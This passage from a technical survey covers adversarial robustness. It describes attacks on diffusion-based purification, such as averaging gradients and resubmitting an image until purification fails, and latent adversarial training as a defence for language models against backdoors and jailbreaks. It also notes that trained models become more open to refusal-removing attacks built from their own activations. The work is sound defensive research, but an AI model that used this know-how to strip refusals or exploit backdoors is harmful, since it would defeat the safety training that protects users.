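Stronger tests lowered that figure considerably. An attacker has to compute gradients through many denoising steps, and the gradients differ each time because the noise is random. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a shortened version of the process and averaged them over repeated runs, which reduced the accuracy of one such defence to about 47%.

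*DiffBreak* (2025) challenges both the explanation for diffusion purification's robustness and the reported numbers. It argues that a gradient attack can steer the diffusion model itself, so that its output is still adversarial. It also points out that most tests count only a single attempt, whereas an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until one random purification fails.

Unlike DMAT, purification can protect an existing classifier without retraining it. But the generator has to run on every image at test time, and purification is much harder to evaluate than DMAT.

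### Latent adversarial training of language models

Latent adversarial training perturbs a network's own hidden activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In DMAT, "latent" refers instead to the codes of a separate generator. The survey by Guo and colleagues also uses "latent-space attacks" to mean changes to a model's internal representations.

If $f_1$ stands for the layers before the chosen point and $f_2$ for the layers after it, the objective is

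$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_2(f_1(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The search works like PGD but needs gradients only through the later layers. Perturbing activations is particularly convenient for language models because activations are numbers that an attack can adjust gradually, whereas the input is a sequence of words or word fragments, which it cannot change by a small amount.

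In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used the method against failures for which they had no examples. These included backdoors, where tampered training data makes a model misbehave whenever its input contains a secret trigger, and types of attack left out of training. In image classification, text classification and text generation, latent adversarial training usually gave better robustness to new attacks and better performance on clean data than adversarial training on inputs.

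Their perturbations only made the correct answer less likely. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, chose perturbations to cause a particular bad outcome. For a harmful request, the attack changes the activations to make the model comply, and training teaches the model to refuse anyway. This improved resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It outperformed a method that trains on adversarial prompts, with orders of magnitude less computation. It also helped remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

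DMAT and latent adversarial training are both based on the idea that a small change to a compressed representation can represent a large and meaningful change to the input. In both methods, training on such changes is meant to protect against attacks that nobody specified in advance. Every perturbed code in DMAT produces an image that an attacker could submit, whereas a perturbed activation in latent adversarial training may not correspond to any input.

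For example, suppose a layer turns one input value $a$ into the pair $(a, 2a)$. An input of 3 gives (3, 6). An attack on the activations could change this to (3.5, 5.5), which no input can produce because the second number is not twice the first. Training against such activations may use some of the network's capacity on cases that never arise. The bound $\epsilon$ also doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the input, and training does not cover real attacks that move the activations further than $\epsilon$.

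The wider search can also protect against inputs whose words or pixels are very different from the original's. If the later layers handle every state in the ball correctly, they handle any input whose activations fall inside it. Perceptual adversarial training with the classifier's own features has a similar aim, but it still requires an actual image for every perturbation.

Training on activations can also introduce new weaknesses. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examined how Llama 2 7B, a language model, represents refusal. After latent adversarial training, two directions in activation space accounted for about 75% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, a higher share than in the comparison models. The model resisted attacks that removed refusal directions taken from other models, but it was more vulnerable to attacks using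 directions computed from its own activations.

Lau and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches for images by using an invertible network as the classifier and its features as the latent space. DMAT-style training would then no longer need a separate generator, because inverting the network would turn each perturbed set of features back into an input, though it might not look like a natural photograph.
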